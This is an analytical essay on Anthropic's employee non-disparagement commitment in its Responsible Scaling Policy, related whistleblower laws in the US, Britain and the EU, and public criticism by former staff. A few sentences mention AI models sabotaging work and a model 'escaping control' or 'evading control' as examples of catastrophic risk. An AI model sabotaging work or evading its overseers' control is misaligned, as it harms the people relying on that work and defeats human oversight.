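The founder argued that people should not equate Anthropic's conduct with OpenAI's, because anyone who refused to sign at Anthropic had much less to lose. In a hypothetical example, an engineer earns $25,000 a month and leaves with $200,000 in savings and $1.5 million in vested equity. One employer offers three months' pay, or $75,000, for a promise not to disparage it. Another offers no new money and threatens to cancel the vested equity unless the engineer makes the same promise.

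| Invented figures | Only severance at stake | Vested equity at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth after signing | $1,775,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Wealth after refusing | $1,700,000 | $200,000 |
| Price of refusing | $75,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Price in months of salary | 3 | 60 |
| Share of wealth lost by refusing | about 4% | about 88% |

If the engineer would give up $300,000 to remain free to criticise the company, they will refuse the severance but sign to keep the equity.

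A severance offer can still be hard to refuse. In another invented example, a junior employee earns $8,000 a month, has $12,000 saved and owns no vested equity. Three months' severance is $24,000, so this person leaves with $36,000 by signing or $12,000 by refusing, perhaps after an unexpected dismissal and with rent to pay. The $24,000 lost by refusing is far less than the engineer's $75,000 but a far larger share of what the person has.

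Less money was at stake at Anthropic, so silence among people who left is somewhat better evidence that they had no grave complaint than silence at OpenAI was before its reversal. Someone who knew of a grave danger would probably turn down $75,000 to be able to warn people, but might not turn down $1.5 million. This applies only to complaints that people already had when they signed. Someone who accepted severance in 2022 could not take into account what Anthropic would do in 2026, yet a clause with no end date covers criticism of that too.

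## The commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

About three months after McCandlish's comments, Anthropic put a version of his promise into its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks from its models. The newest version of the RSP appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Under the heading "Employee agreements", the company promises not to bind employees, job candidates or former employees to non-disparagement terms that could "impede or discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns". Any non-disparagement clause in an agreement it offers will not stop the signer from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

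### When Anthropic made the commitment

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023. The commitment almost certainly dates from version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. It is very unlikely to be older, because McCandlish would surely have cited such a promise in July 2024 if one had existed. The commitment is in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). In the changelog, Anthropic describes versions 2.1 and 2.2 as updates to capability thresholds and security rules, which leaves version 2.0. The changelog entry for 2.0 does not mention employee agreements, but it does refer to "new procedures related to internal governance", and the commitment is under "Internal Governance" in version 2.2.

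Anthropic has not changed the wording of the non-disparagement commitment since version 2.2, although version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 24 February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite that replaced the policy's central promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In version 3.0, the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

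The employee commitment may have survived because it is easy to keep. A pause could lose Anthropic customers and its position among competitors, whereas an exception in a severance letter exposes it to little more than some unwelcome criticism. The commitment's survival is therefore weak evidence that the company would keep it if a former employee's criticism began to harm its business.

### What Anthropic may still ask people to sign

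The commitment is stronger than McCandlish's promise of non-enforcement, which left existing clauses in people's contracts. Under the RSP, the text of any new clause must leave the signer free to raise safety concerns. The word "publicly" also makes clear that the commitment covers more than feedback sent to the company.

Anthropic can still use non-disparagement clauses. It could, for example, offer a dismissed engineer three months' pay in return for never criticising its products, prices or managers, provided the engineer remained free to raise safety concerns and disclose the clause. It has made a broader promise to the outside experts who review its Risk Reports, which are published assessments of the dangers of its models. They must protect confidential information, but Anthropic will not otherwise restrict what they publish, even about its own conduct in connection with the review.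 If former employees had the same terms, nobody would need to decide which of their criticisms were about safety.

The wording of Anthropic's commitment leaves some doubt about how strict it is. The company will not "impose" obligations that could "discourage" people from speaking, and a clause that it "offers" will not "preclude" them from speaking. Discouraging someone is much easier than precluding them, and even a clause with a safety exception discourages some people, because cautious signers avoid subjects the exception might not cover. Read strictly, the ban on discouragement would rule out almost every non-disparagement clause, yet Anthropic expected to offer some, since it set conditions for them. The difference in verbs may be only stylistic, or Anthropic may regard employment contracts as imposed, because refusing one means losing the job, and severance agreements as offered. In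 the second case, staff who sign on joining would have stronger protection than people who sign on leaving.

In Neel Nanda's agreement, a separate confidentiality clause kept the non-disparagement clause secret. The RSP does not rule this out, because Anthropic's promise is only that the non-disparagement clause itself will not prevent disclosure. Anthropic almost certainly did not intend to allow such concealment, and would find it very hard to defend if it came out. A more practical limit is that signers may disclose only the "existence" of the clause. The policy gives them no right to publish its wording or the sum they received, so outsiders may learn that a former employee signed a clause with a safety exception without being able to judge how wide the exception is.

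People who signed before October 2024 gain less from the commitment. Anthropic wrote it in the future tense and did not announce that it was releasing anyone. A signer could reasonably argue that a clause with no end date continues to impose an obligation on a former employee, which Anthropic has promised not to do where safety is concerned. The company could answer that it imposed the obligation years earlier. Unless they have obtained a release, these signers still depend mainly on the July 2024 promise not to enforce such clauses.

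### Which criticisms count as safety concerns

Anthropic does not define "safety concerns" in the commitment or in the glossary to version 2.2. Most readers would take the phrase to include dangers such as a chatbot that encourages suicide. The RSP is about catastrophic risk, a term that the company reserves in version 3.4 for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and one could argue that the exception is equally narrow. But Anthropic chose a more ordinary phrase for this commitment, which supports the broader reading.

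The difficult cases are about the company's conduct more than its models. Suppose a former employee has signed a clause with exactly the exception that the RSP requires, and publishes criticisms based only on public information. Whether the exception covers a criticism can depend heavily on how the former employee words it.

| Subject | Probably within the exception | Probably outside it |
|---|---|---|
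| Lobbying | Anthropic lobbied to remove mandatory testing from an AI bill | Anthropic lobbied for lower taxes on data centres |
| A military contract | The model is too unreliable to help select targets | No company should work for the armed forces |
| An executive's honesty | The executive misdescribed safety tests to a regulator | The executive broke a promise about promotions |
| Pay | Bonuses reward staff for releasing models before testing is complete | Salaries are unfair |

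Criticism often mixes safety concerns with other complaints. Someone who thinks an executive lied about promotions may mention it because they no longer believe the executive's assurances about testing. This is relevant to safety because the public has to take much of what the company reports about its models on trust, but a lawyer for Anthropic could call it an ordinary workplace grievance. Similarly, a critic of a military contract may believe both that the model is unreliable and that the work is wrong, and would have to leave out the second objection to be sure of staying within the exception.

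Anthropic has given one indication that it takes a fairly wide view. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, it said its whistleblowing policy covered misleading communications about AI capabilities, discrepancies between public claims and internal practices, and pressure to compromise safety standards. A former employee could cite this answer in support of the criticisms in the table about misdescribed safety tests and bonuses for early releases. However, the answer is about what staff may report through official channels and does not commit Anthropic to reading a severance agreement the same way.

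### Who decides, and who can rely on the answer

Under version 3.4, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member who oversees the policy, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic added that it would follow the judgement of the RSO or the chief executive where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, and would aim to clarify the text in the next update. The chief executive might therefore have decided whether a former employee's accusation of dishonesty against him was a safety concern.

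However, the RSO interprets the policy and has no special authority over the contract. If Anthropic sued, a judge or arbitrator would decide what the clause meant. That offers some protection, but most people would want an answer before publishing anything, and the policy names no independent person who could give one.

The commitment lists employees, candidates and former employees, but not contractors. This may be an oversight, but it could matter because Nanda's agreement called him "the Consultant". Anthropic said in the survey that its whistleblowing policy protected contractors and self-employed workers from retaliation, but that protection does not restrict what Anthropic may ask them to sign.

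A former employee also cannot count on the commitment staying in the policy. Anthropic describes the RSP as "voluntary". The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which does not have to agree. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to publish a new version before it took effect. Since version 3.0, it may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so the board could withdraw the commitment without advance notice.

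Anthropic's board can rewrite the policy, but doing so would not change a signed contract, so a rewrite matters less to someone whose contract contains the exception. The commitment matters most when a lawyer is drafting the agreement. If the lawyer leaves out the exception by mistake, the signer can rely only on the policy. Courts sometimes hold a company to a clear promise that someone has relied on, but few former employees would want to bring the test case. Anyone offered severance by Anthropic therefore has reason to check that the agreement itself contains the exception, and to ask for it if it is missing.

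### Reporting a breach of the policy

Because the commitment is part of the RSP, a severance letter that violates it also breaches the RSP, and people can report it as a breach. Anthropic published its rules for such reports, the "RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy", in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which had been campaigning since July for AI companies to publish such policies, gave an early outside assessment in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI called the policy partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handled other misconduct and violations of law under policies it had not published.

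Staff could still report anonymously through an outside service, NAVEX. Reports went to the RSO, by then co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they were about the RSO's behaviour. Anthropic also committed to verifying compliance with the policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI found this promising but noted that the company gave no details of what it would measure.

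Anthropic announced on its policy page in March 2026 that it had updated the document. The new version, released to staff in February, added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally could help an employee who suspects a drafting error in a severance letter but doesn't want to accuse anyone.

The update was meant to match version 3.0 of the RSP, in which Anthropic had strengthened its promises about reporting. In version 2.2, it promised a process for notifying the RSO anonymously, a way to escalate reports about the RSO to the board, and regular updates to the board on "substantial cases". Since version 3.0, staff can take a complaint either to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic must also investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter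 on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones.

If a report concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. That member could be the president, Daniela Amodei, so the rule does not guarantee a director other than her or Dario Amodei, which a LessWrong commenter had asked for in 2024. Anthropic must promptly notify the board of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and "may" then notify the public. A defective severance clause would probably not qualify as a material safety risk, so it would reach the board in a quarterly update and might never become public.

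The limited outside evidence on retaliation is favourable. In an analysis of whistleblowing policies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for listing prohibited forms of retaliation, a criterion that requires specific examples such as demotion, harassment and dismissal. In its survey answers, Anthropic said its policy set out disciplinary consequences for retaliation and a procedure for investigating complaints, but it did not select the option for concrete remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement.

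The institute also gave full marks for informing staff of their right to approach outside bodies without reporting internally first, and for protecting reports to government AI safety institutes. Anthropic told the institute that it protected disclosures to regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups under every condition in the questionnaire, including imminent risk of serious harm and a reasonable fear of retaliation. Protection for going to a journalist after internal channels have failed is narrower than freedom to criticise the company at any time.

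In its published policy, Anthropic treats raising an RSP concern internally as legally protected activity, but AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic had in mind. Breaking a voluntary policy is not necessarily illegal, and whistleblower statutes often protect only people who report a violation of law. AIWI also cited US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. The share is high partly because employers usually learn who has complained to them and may never learn who has complained to a regulator, but it is still a reason for staff to use the anonymous option.

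The policy gives former employees limited help. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that they had the same protection and reporting channels as current employees. A former employee who discovers that their severance agreement lacks the safety exception can therefore report it anonymously, although the details may identify them. But most of the retaliation that such policies prohibit, such as dismissal and demotion, cannot happen to someone who has already left. Former employees have more to fear from a lawsuit or a bad reference, and complaining to Anthropic does not release them from agreements they have signed.

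### Whether anyone has checked

The RSP is good evidence that Anthropic has made a public promise specific enough for a single leaked contract to show a breach. Signers are now allowed to disclose that they have a non-disparagement clause, so a breach is also more likely to come out than it was in 2023. Mikhail Samin was looking for broken promises when he wrote his late 2025 essay, but he did not identify any agreement as later than October 2024. However, the policy is not evidence of what people have signed, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a current template.

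In the survey, Anthropic went further than it had in the RSP. The institute asked whether any of its employment, separation or settlement agreements contained non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing concerns about AI safety. Anthropic chose the answer "No - we do not include such restrictions in our agreements". Taken literally, this means its confidentiality terms never discourage anyone from describing an internal safety problem, which is hard to believe of a company with so many trade secrets. Anthropic may have been thinking of its exceptions for whistleblowers. The answer is also in the present tense, so it does not cover agreements signed in earlier years.

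The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for exceptions to non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. A company could meet that criterion by making an "explicit statement" that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing, without changing any contracts. Anthropic scored 0 for independent certification of its whistleblowing system, as did all the other companies, and 4.7 overall, just below the highest score of 4.9.

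The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, the best grade of the nine companies. Its overall grade of C+ was also the highest, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic has so far not weakened its promise on employee agreements, at least in the written policy.

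Some reviewers have had access to information from inside the company. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. This is a useful precedent, but METR was assessing the risk that AI models would sabotage people's work and had no reason to read severance agreements.

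In October 2024, Anthropic also disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the original RSP, such as completing a set of evaluations three days late. All four concerned model testing, and the review covered a period before the company had made any commitment about employee agreements.

Anthropic promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and this review is the best opportunity to check the commitment. A reviewer could read the current severance template and a sample of agreements signed since October 2024, including some from outside the United States, and report whether each contained the safety exception. This would not take long, and the reviewer would not need to name anyone. But the annual review covers only the policy's "main procedural commitments", and Anthropic may not count employee agreements among them. No published review appears to have examined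 these agreements.

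## What the law lets such clauses forbid

Several statutes prevent Anthropic from enforcing parts of a non-disparagement clause, even if the signer agreed to them. None bans such clauses outright. How much speech the statutes protect depends mostly on whether the company broke a law and whom the speaker tells.

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco accepted severance from an AI company and signed a promise never to disparage the company, with no exceptions. The engineer now wants to report to a regulator that the company broke a safety law, tell a newspaper that a lawful release was reckless, and write a post calling the company's leaders untrustworthy.

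### Unlawful acts, told to anyone

The engineer's first statement, about a broken safety law, gets its widest protection from section 12964.5 of California's Government Code, which took its present form in the California Legislature's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021). Under this section, a separation agreement may not prohibit an employee from disclosing information about "unlawful acts in the workplace". The phrase covers harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful, so the engineer does not have to be right about the law. The section does not limit who may receive the information, so the engineer can take it to a regulator or a newspaper.

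The company might reply that releasing a model to customers is not an act "in the workplace", since the section belongs to a statute mainly about discrimination. The wide definition weakens that argument but doesn't quite defeat it.

Any clause that restricts what an employee may disclose about workplace conditions must also state, in wording close to the statute's, that the signer may still discuss unlawful acts. A provision that breaks these rules is unenforceable, so if the statement is missing, the signer can argue that the whole non-disparagement clause fails, which would also leave them free to make other lawful criticisms. The rule took effect in January 2022, less than a year after Anthropic's founders announced the company, so it applied to nearly every severance agreement Anthropic has offered in California. Without a published agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether the company's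 old default terms included the statement.

California's statute still lets employers keep the amount of severance secret and protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. It doesn't apply to a negotiated settlement of a discrimination or harassment claim the employee has already filed. Employers must tell departing staff that they may consult a lawyer, and must allow a reasonable time of at least five business days to do so. The seven-day deadlines OpenAI set in 2024 would usually have met that minimum, though a week may not be a reasonable time to study a contract worth millions of dollars.

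None of this helps with the newspaper interview, because the release was lawful. It helps with the post only to the extent that the engineer cites unlawful conduct as the reason for distrusting the leaders.

### Working conditions and *McLaren Macomb*

Section 7 of the federal National Labor Relations Act gives employees, unionised or not, the right to act and speak together to improve their pay and conditions. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, applied that right to severance agreements in *McLaren Macomb* (2023).

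A Michigan hospital offered severance to 11 employees it had permanently furloughed. In return, they had to keep the terms secret and make no statement to the hospital's employees or the public that could "disparage or harm the image" of the hospital. All 11 signed. The Board held that the offer itself broke the law, whether or not anyone signed, because the employees could get the money only by giving up Section 7 rights. The Board objected that the disparagement ban had no end date, did not define disparagement, and also covered the hospital's affiliates, officers and representatives. It also objected that the confidentiality clause stopped employees from disclosing even the existence of an unlawful provision.

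Neel Nanda's agreement had several of the same features, but the American rule probably did not apply to a consultant's contract that relied on a British statute. If Anthropic offered a similar agreement to ordinary American staff after February 2023, it would have been hard to defend.

Section 7 covers former employees and extends to statements in newspapers and on social media. But the speech must relate to a labour dispute and must not be so "disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue" that it loses protection. A post that calls the leaders untrustworthy because they broke promises about pay or punished staff who raised concerns has a fair claim to protection. The interview about a reckless release has a weaker claim, because such a release mainly endangers people outside the company. The engineer would have to connect the release to working conditions, for example by describing pressure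 on staff to skip tests.

*McLaren* could still help the engineer indirectly. The Board judges the clause as written, so an overbroad clause is unlawful even if the signer wants to talk about something other than work. But employees must normally file a charge within six months of the violation, and few people who have just lost a job think to do so.

The rule also leaves out supervisors, as the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) notes. The Act defines them by their authority over other staff, such as the power to hire, dismiss or direct them using independent judgement. High pay alone does not exclude anyone. In *Valley Radiology*, a judge applied the Board's test to a radiologist whose employer had offered to forgive about $25,000 of a signing bonus in return for similar promises (Radiology Business, *Radiology practice’s severance agreement is unlawful, National Labor Relations Board rules*).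 The rule would probably cover a well-paid AI researcher who manages nobody, but probably not the head of a safety team, who is more likely to have heard the leaders explain a decision.

*McLaren* still appears to be in force in early December 2026, but may not last. A federal appeals court upheld the result against the hospital without deciding whether the Board had been right to change its test, according to the law firm Fredrikson. In February 2025 the NLRB's acting general counsel withdrew the agency's guidance on the decision, but that did not change the law. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) describes a judge relying on *McLaren* as recently as May 2026. The Board itself applied it on 7 April, but only because it lacked the three votes it customarily requires to overturn precedent, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for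 Now*.

A third Republican member has since joined the NLRB, on 17 August, giving the party a 3–1 majority (Brightmine, 2026). Nine days later General Counsel Crystal Carey listed *McLaren* among the precedents she wanted to overturn and pointed to a brief she had filed in *Valley Radiology*, as Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* recounts. The new majority first reversed a precedent in September, one on disciplining workers for outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

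The NLRB General Counsel has filed a brief against *McLaren* and proposes replacing it with a standard under which the disputed non-disparagement clause would still be unlawful but the confidentiality clause would be lawful, so employers could more easily keep their agreements secret. As a fallback, the General Counsel asks the Board to return to its 2020 rulings, which allowed an employer to offer almost any terms unless it had also broken labour law in some other way. The hospital's clauses had passed that test before the Board changed it.

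Employers can avoid the dispute by drafting narrower clauses. In a footnote to an April 2026 ruling, administrative law judge Amchan (2026) contrasted *McLaren* with an agreement that banned only defamatory or maliciously false statements. Such a clause adds little to ordinary defamation law, and the engineer could still make all three statements honestly.

### Reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission

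Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule makes no exception for senior employees and applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards.

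At an AI company, the rule matters most when a safety problem also means the company has misled investors. If a company tells investors that it completes certain tests before every release but does not, a former employee can report this to the SEC whatever they have signed. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 gives its former staff many more statements to compare with what they saw. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it does not cover the same complaint sent to a newspaper. In 2024, whistleblowers went to the SEC to ask it to investigate OpenAI's agreements.

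### SB 53 and catastrophic risk

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, contains the first American whistleblower provisions written for frontier AI companies. It bars frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, from adopting, enforcing or entering into a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from making certain disclosures. Because the ban covers enforcement, it can also apply to older agreements.

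Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and killing or injuring someone. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would normally qualify, but an engineer who came across evidence of such a risk while working on the billing system would not. Lawmakers dropped contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and the definition does not mention former employees. A company therefore could not offer a safety researcher a severance contract that blocks these disclosures, but it is less clear whether the Act protects someone who makes a report a year after leaving.

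The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the Act's rules on transparency and incident reporting, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve any breach of law, but it must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through means such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading control. A chatbot that encourages individual users to harm themselves would not meet this threshold.

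The permitted recipients are the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or the public. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines them. The public may therefore learn little more than that someone gave a warning, even if the authorities received it in full.

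SB 53 may protect more speech than its whistleblower chapter suggests. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. Breaking a promise in the framework is therefore now unlawful. Under section 12964.5, a former employee with reasonable cause to suspect such a breach could arguably describe it to a newspaper, despite a non-disparagement clause. This argument depends on reading the section's phrase "in the workplace" broadly, and it would cover only promises in the framework that the company publishes under the Act, not a promise made only in a blog post.

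### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced a bill for wider protection, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025. Grassley presented it partly as a response to separation agreements. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as chilling disclosures by current and former staff, and reports that 22 groups had endorsed the bill. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, records no action since the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

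The bill would fill several gaps in SB 53. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it would cover former employees and independent contractors, and protect reports to Congress as well as to regulators and supervisors. Workers could not waive these rights by contract. An employer that retaliated could have to reinstate the worker and pay double the wages owed.

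Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find weaknesses in it. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no federal law would also have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill would stop employers from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against a protected disclosure, but it would not expressly stop them from using agreements to discourage such disclosures. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose a ban, modelled on Rule 21F-17, that explicitly mentions non-disparagement agreements. As drafted, the bill also would not protect an employee who gives a newspaper interview, and they want it to cover disclosure to the public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

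### Britain and the European Union

British and European law are the most useful comparisons for the non-US contracts that Anthropic mentioned in 2024, and both give people more freedom to go to the press.

In Britain, Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement so far as it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Many contractors count as workers. The exception for Part IVA in Nanda's agreement therefore gave him no rights beyond those he already had by law.

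To be protected when disclosing information to a newspaper, a worker must also reasonably believe it to be substantially true, act reasonably in the circumstances, and not act for personal gain. Normally they must also have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes this last condition for exceptionally serious matters. A British engineer whose managers had ignored a warning that a model could help people make poisons might therefore be able to tell a newspaper. The engineer would have to give facts, because the Act protects the disclosure of information, and a bare opinion that the release was reckless would not qualify.

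The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive similarly prevents employers from using contracts to remove its protections, which extend to former workers. It allows public disclosure when the authorities have failed to act in time, when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or when reporting to the authorities would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing. The information must concern a breach of EU law in a field the directive covers, but a breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without plainly violating it. Since August 2026 those fields have included the EU's AI Act, so a company that ignored its duties under that Act could not use a non-disparagement clause to silence someone who met the conditions. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, some of which provide more protection than it requires.

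### The three statements compared

The table applies these rules to a signer who is not a supervisor and whose clause has no exceptions.

| Rule | Broken safety law, reported to a regulator | Lawful release called reckless in a newspaper | Leaders called untrustworthy in a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| California section 12964.5 | Protected | Not protected | Only what it discloses about unlawful acts |
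| *McLaren Macomb* | Only if linked to working conditions | Only if linked to working conditions | Possibly, if about the treatment of staff |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | If told to the SEC and about securities law | Not protected | Not protected |
| SB 53 | Protected for covered employees, if told to a listed authority | Not protected | Not protected |
| British law | Protected | Sometimes, if it gives facts about a danger and meets the press tests | Rarely |
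| EU directive | Protected if a covered EU law was broken | Not protected, unless the release defeated a covered law's purpose | Rarely |

The engineer's interview has the least protection in California because it neither reports a suspected breach of law nor is made to an official. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic danger even without a breach, but only if they are made to an official or a colleague. Section 12964.5 protects disclosures to anyone, but only about unlawful conduct. The post can gain some protection if the leaders' dishonesty was illegal or concerned the treatment of staff.

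This leaves much speech about AI safety unprotected, because little of what worries people about AI companies is illegal. For example, no regulator could have acted on Kokotajlo's loss of confidence in OpenAI. Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to exempt safety concerns, which covers some of the speech that the statutes miss. The wording of this voluntary promise therefore matters more than it would in an industry with detailed safety laws.

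### Anthropic's position on whistleblower laws

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Critics also accuse Anthropic of trying to remove the whistleblower protections from SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe.

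Anthropic's letter to the legislature about SB 1047 supports a milder version of the charge. In July 2024, the same month McCandlish promised non-enforcement, Anthropic asked lawmakers to limit the whistleblower section to reports that a company had made false statements about its safety plan or had failed to follow it. It agreed that whistleblower protections made sense in general, but argued that the draft was too broad and could encourage leaks of intellectual property that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

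Under the change, an employee who believed that a model was dangerous, even though the company had followed its plan exactly, would have lost the bill's protection. Other statutes already neglect this kind of lawful but alarming conduct. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable when employees speak to journalists, but much weaker for confidential reports to a state official, which the bill protected. After lawmakers amended several parts of the bill in August, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally endorsing it, but Newsom vetoed it.

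A year later Anthropic still based whistleblower protection on false statements by companies. In July 2025 it proposed a transparency law that would make it illegal for a company to lie about complying with its own safety framework, so that existing whistleblower statutes would apply. That September it endorsed SB 53 and listed the bill's whistleblower protections among the provisions it supported, including protection for reporting substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. According to the analysis for the California Assembly, Anthropic was the only frontier developer that supported the bill.

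By endorsing SB 53, Anthropic backed protection for a kind of report that it had tried to exclude from SB 1047. The new bill was also easier for a company to accept because it protected only staff who work on critical risks and no longer covered contractors. Nothing in the analysis suggests that Anthropic asked to remove contractors. Its requests and its endorsement both concerned what employees may tell officials and managers. Neither bill would have given a former employee the right to criticise a lawful decision in public.

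## What former Anthropic staff have said in public

At least four former employees publicly criticised lawful decisions by Anthropic in 2026, all under their own names, although American law gives little protection for such criticism. Three of them had resigned that year. The fourth, Ivan Vendrov, left in 2023 and has said that Anthropic never offered him a separation agreement. The Associated Press reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (Fortune, 2026) that both Anthropic and OpenAI had had high-profile resignations over safety in recent years. The four former employees wrote or spoke at enough length for readers to compare their criticisms with what a non-disparagement clause would have forbidden.

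### Sharma's letter of February 2026

According to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*, Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from early 2025. He had studied why chatbots flatter their users and developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. On 9 February 2026 he posted his resignation letter on X, then went to work for his last day. He republished the letter that week in *Why I Left Anthropic*.

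The letter is affectionate, and most of the alarm Sharma expresses is about the world, which he thought was in peril from a series of connected crises. He criticises Anthropic in only part of one sentence, where he writes that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including within the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society.

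Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and its vagueness allowed for misreading. Global News listed the AI industry's "sycophancy" among the fears that led Sharma to leave, but he mentions sycophancy in the letter only as something he was glad to have worked on.

Sharma partly explained the vagueness in a footnote to his criticism. He had described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one of them about strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He wrote that he would have liked to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented it. He did not mention a non-disparagement clause, although Anthropic's policy would by then have allowed him to disclose one. He also did not mention equity, though he had probably earned some after more than two years at the company.

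The blogger paddo writes in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the letter reached about a million people on X, and that people inside AI companies usually respond to such resignations with silence. Seven months later, Anthropic's staff reacted very differently to a much harsher message.

### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry altogether.

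*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces several of Coxon's posts. Coxon warned that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He wrote that the people building them sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers toned this down for the press. In other posts, which paddo quotes, he wrote that Anthropic understood the stakes but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so it felt it had to get there first. He suggested the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

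The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and some of the coverage exaggerated how well Coxon knew Anthropic. Fortune ran the Associated Press report under a headline that gave him three years at the company, although the report itself makes clear that the three years include his time at OpenAI. In *Scoop*, an Axios interview, Coxon told Mills (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for just four months. The blogger paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, but Coxon's own figure is more likely to be right. It also fits his statements that employees had to stay six months before any equity vested and that he left two months short of that.

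Axios's headline stated that Coxon "gave up his equity to leave the company". None of his Anthropic equity had vested, so he would have lost it on leaving even if he had said nothing. The headline could remind readers of Daniel Kokotajlo, but he risked losing equity he had already earned by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. Anthropic did not claw back any equity from Coxon and, as far as the interview shows, there was no agreement for him to refuse.

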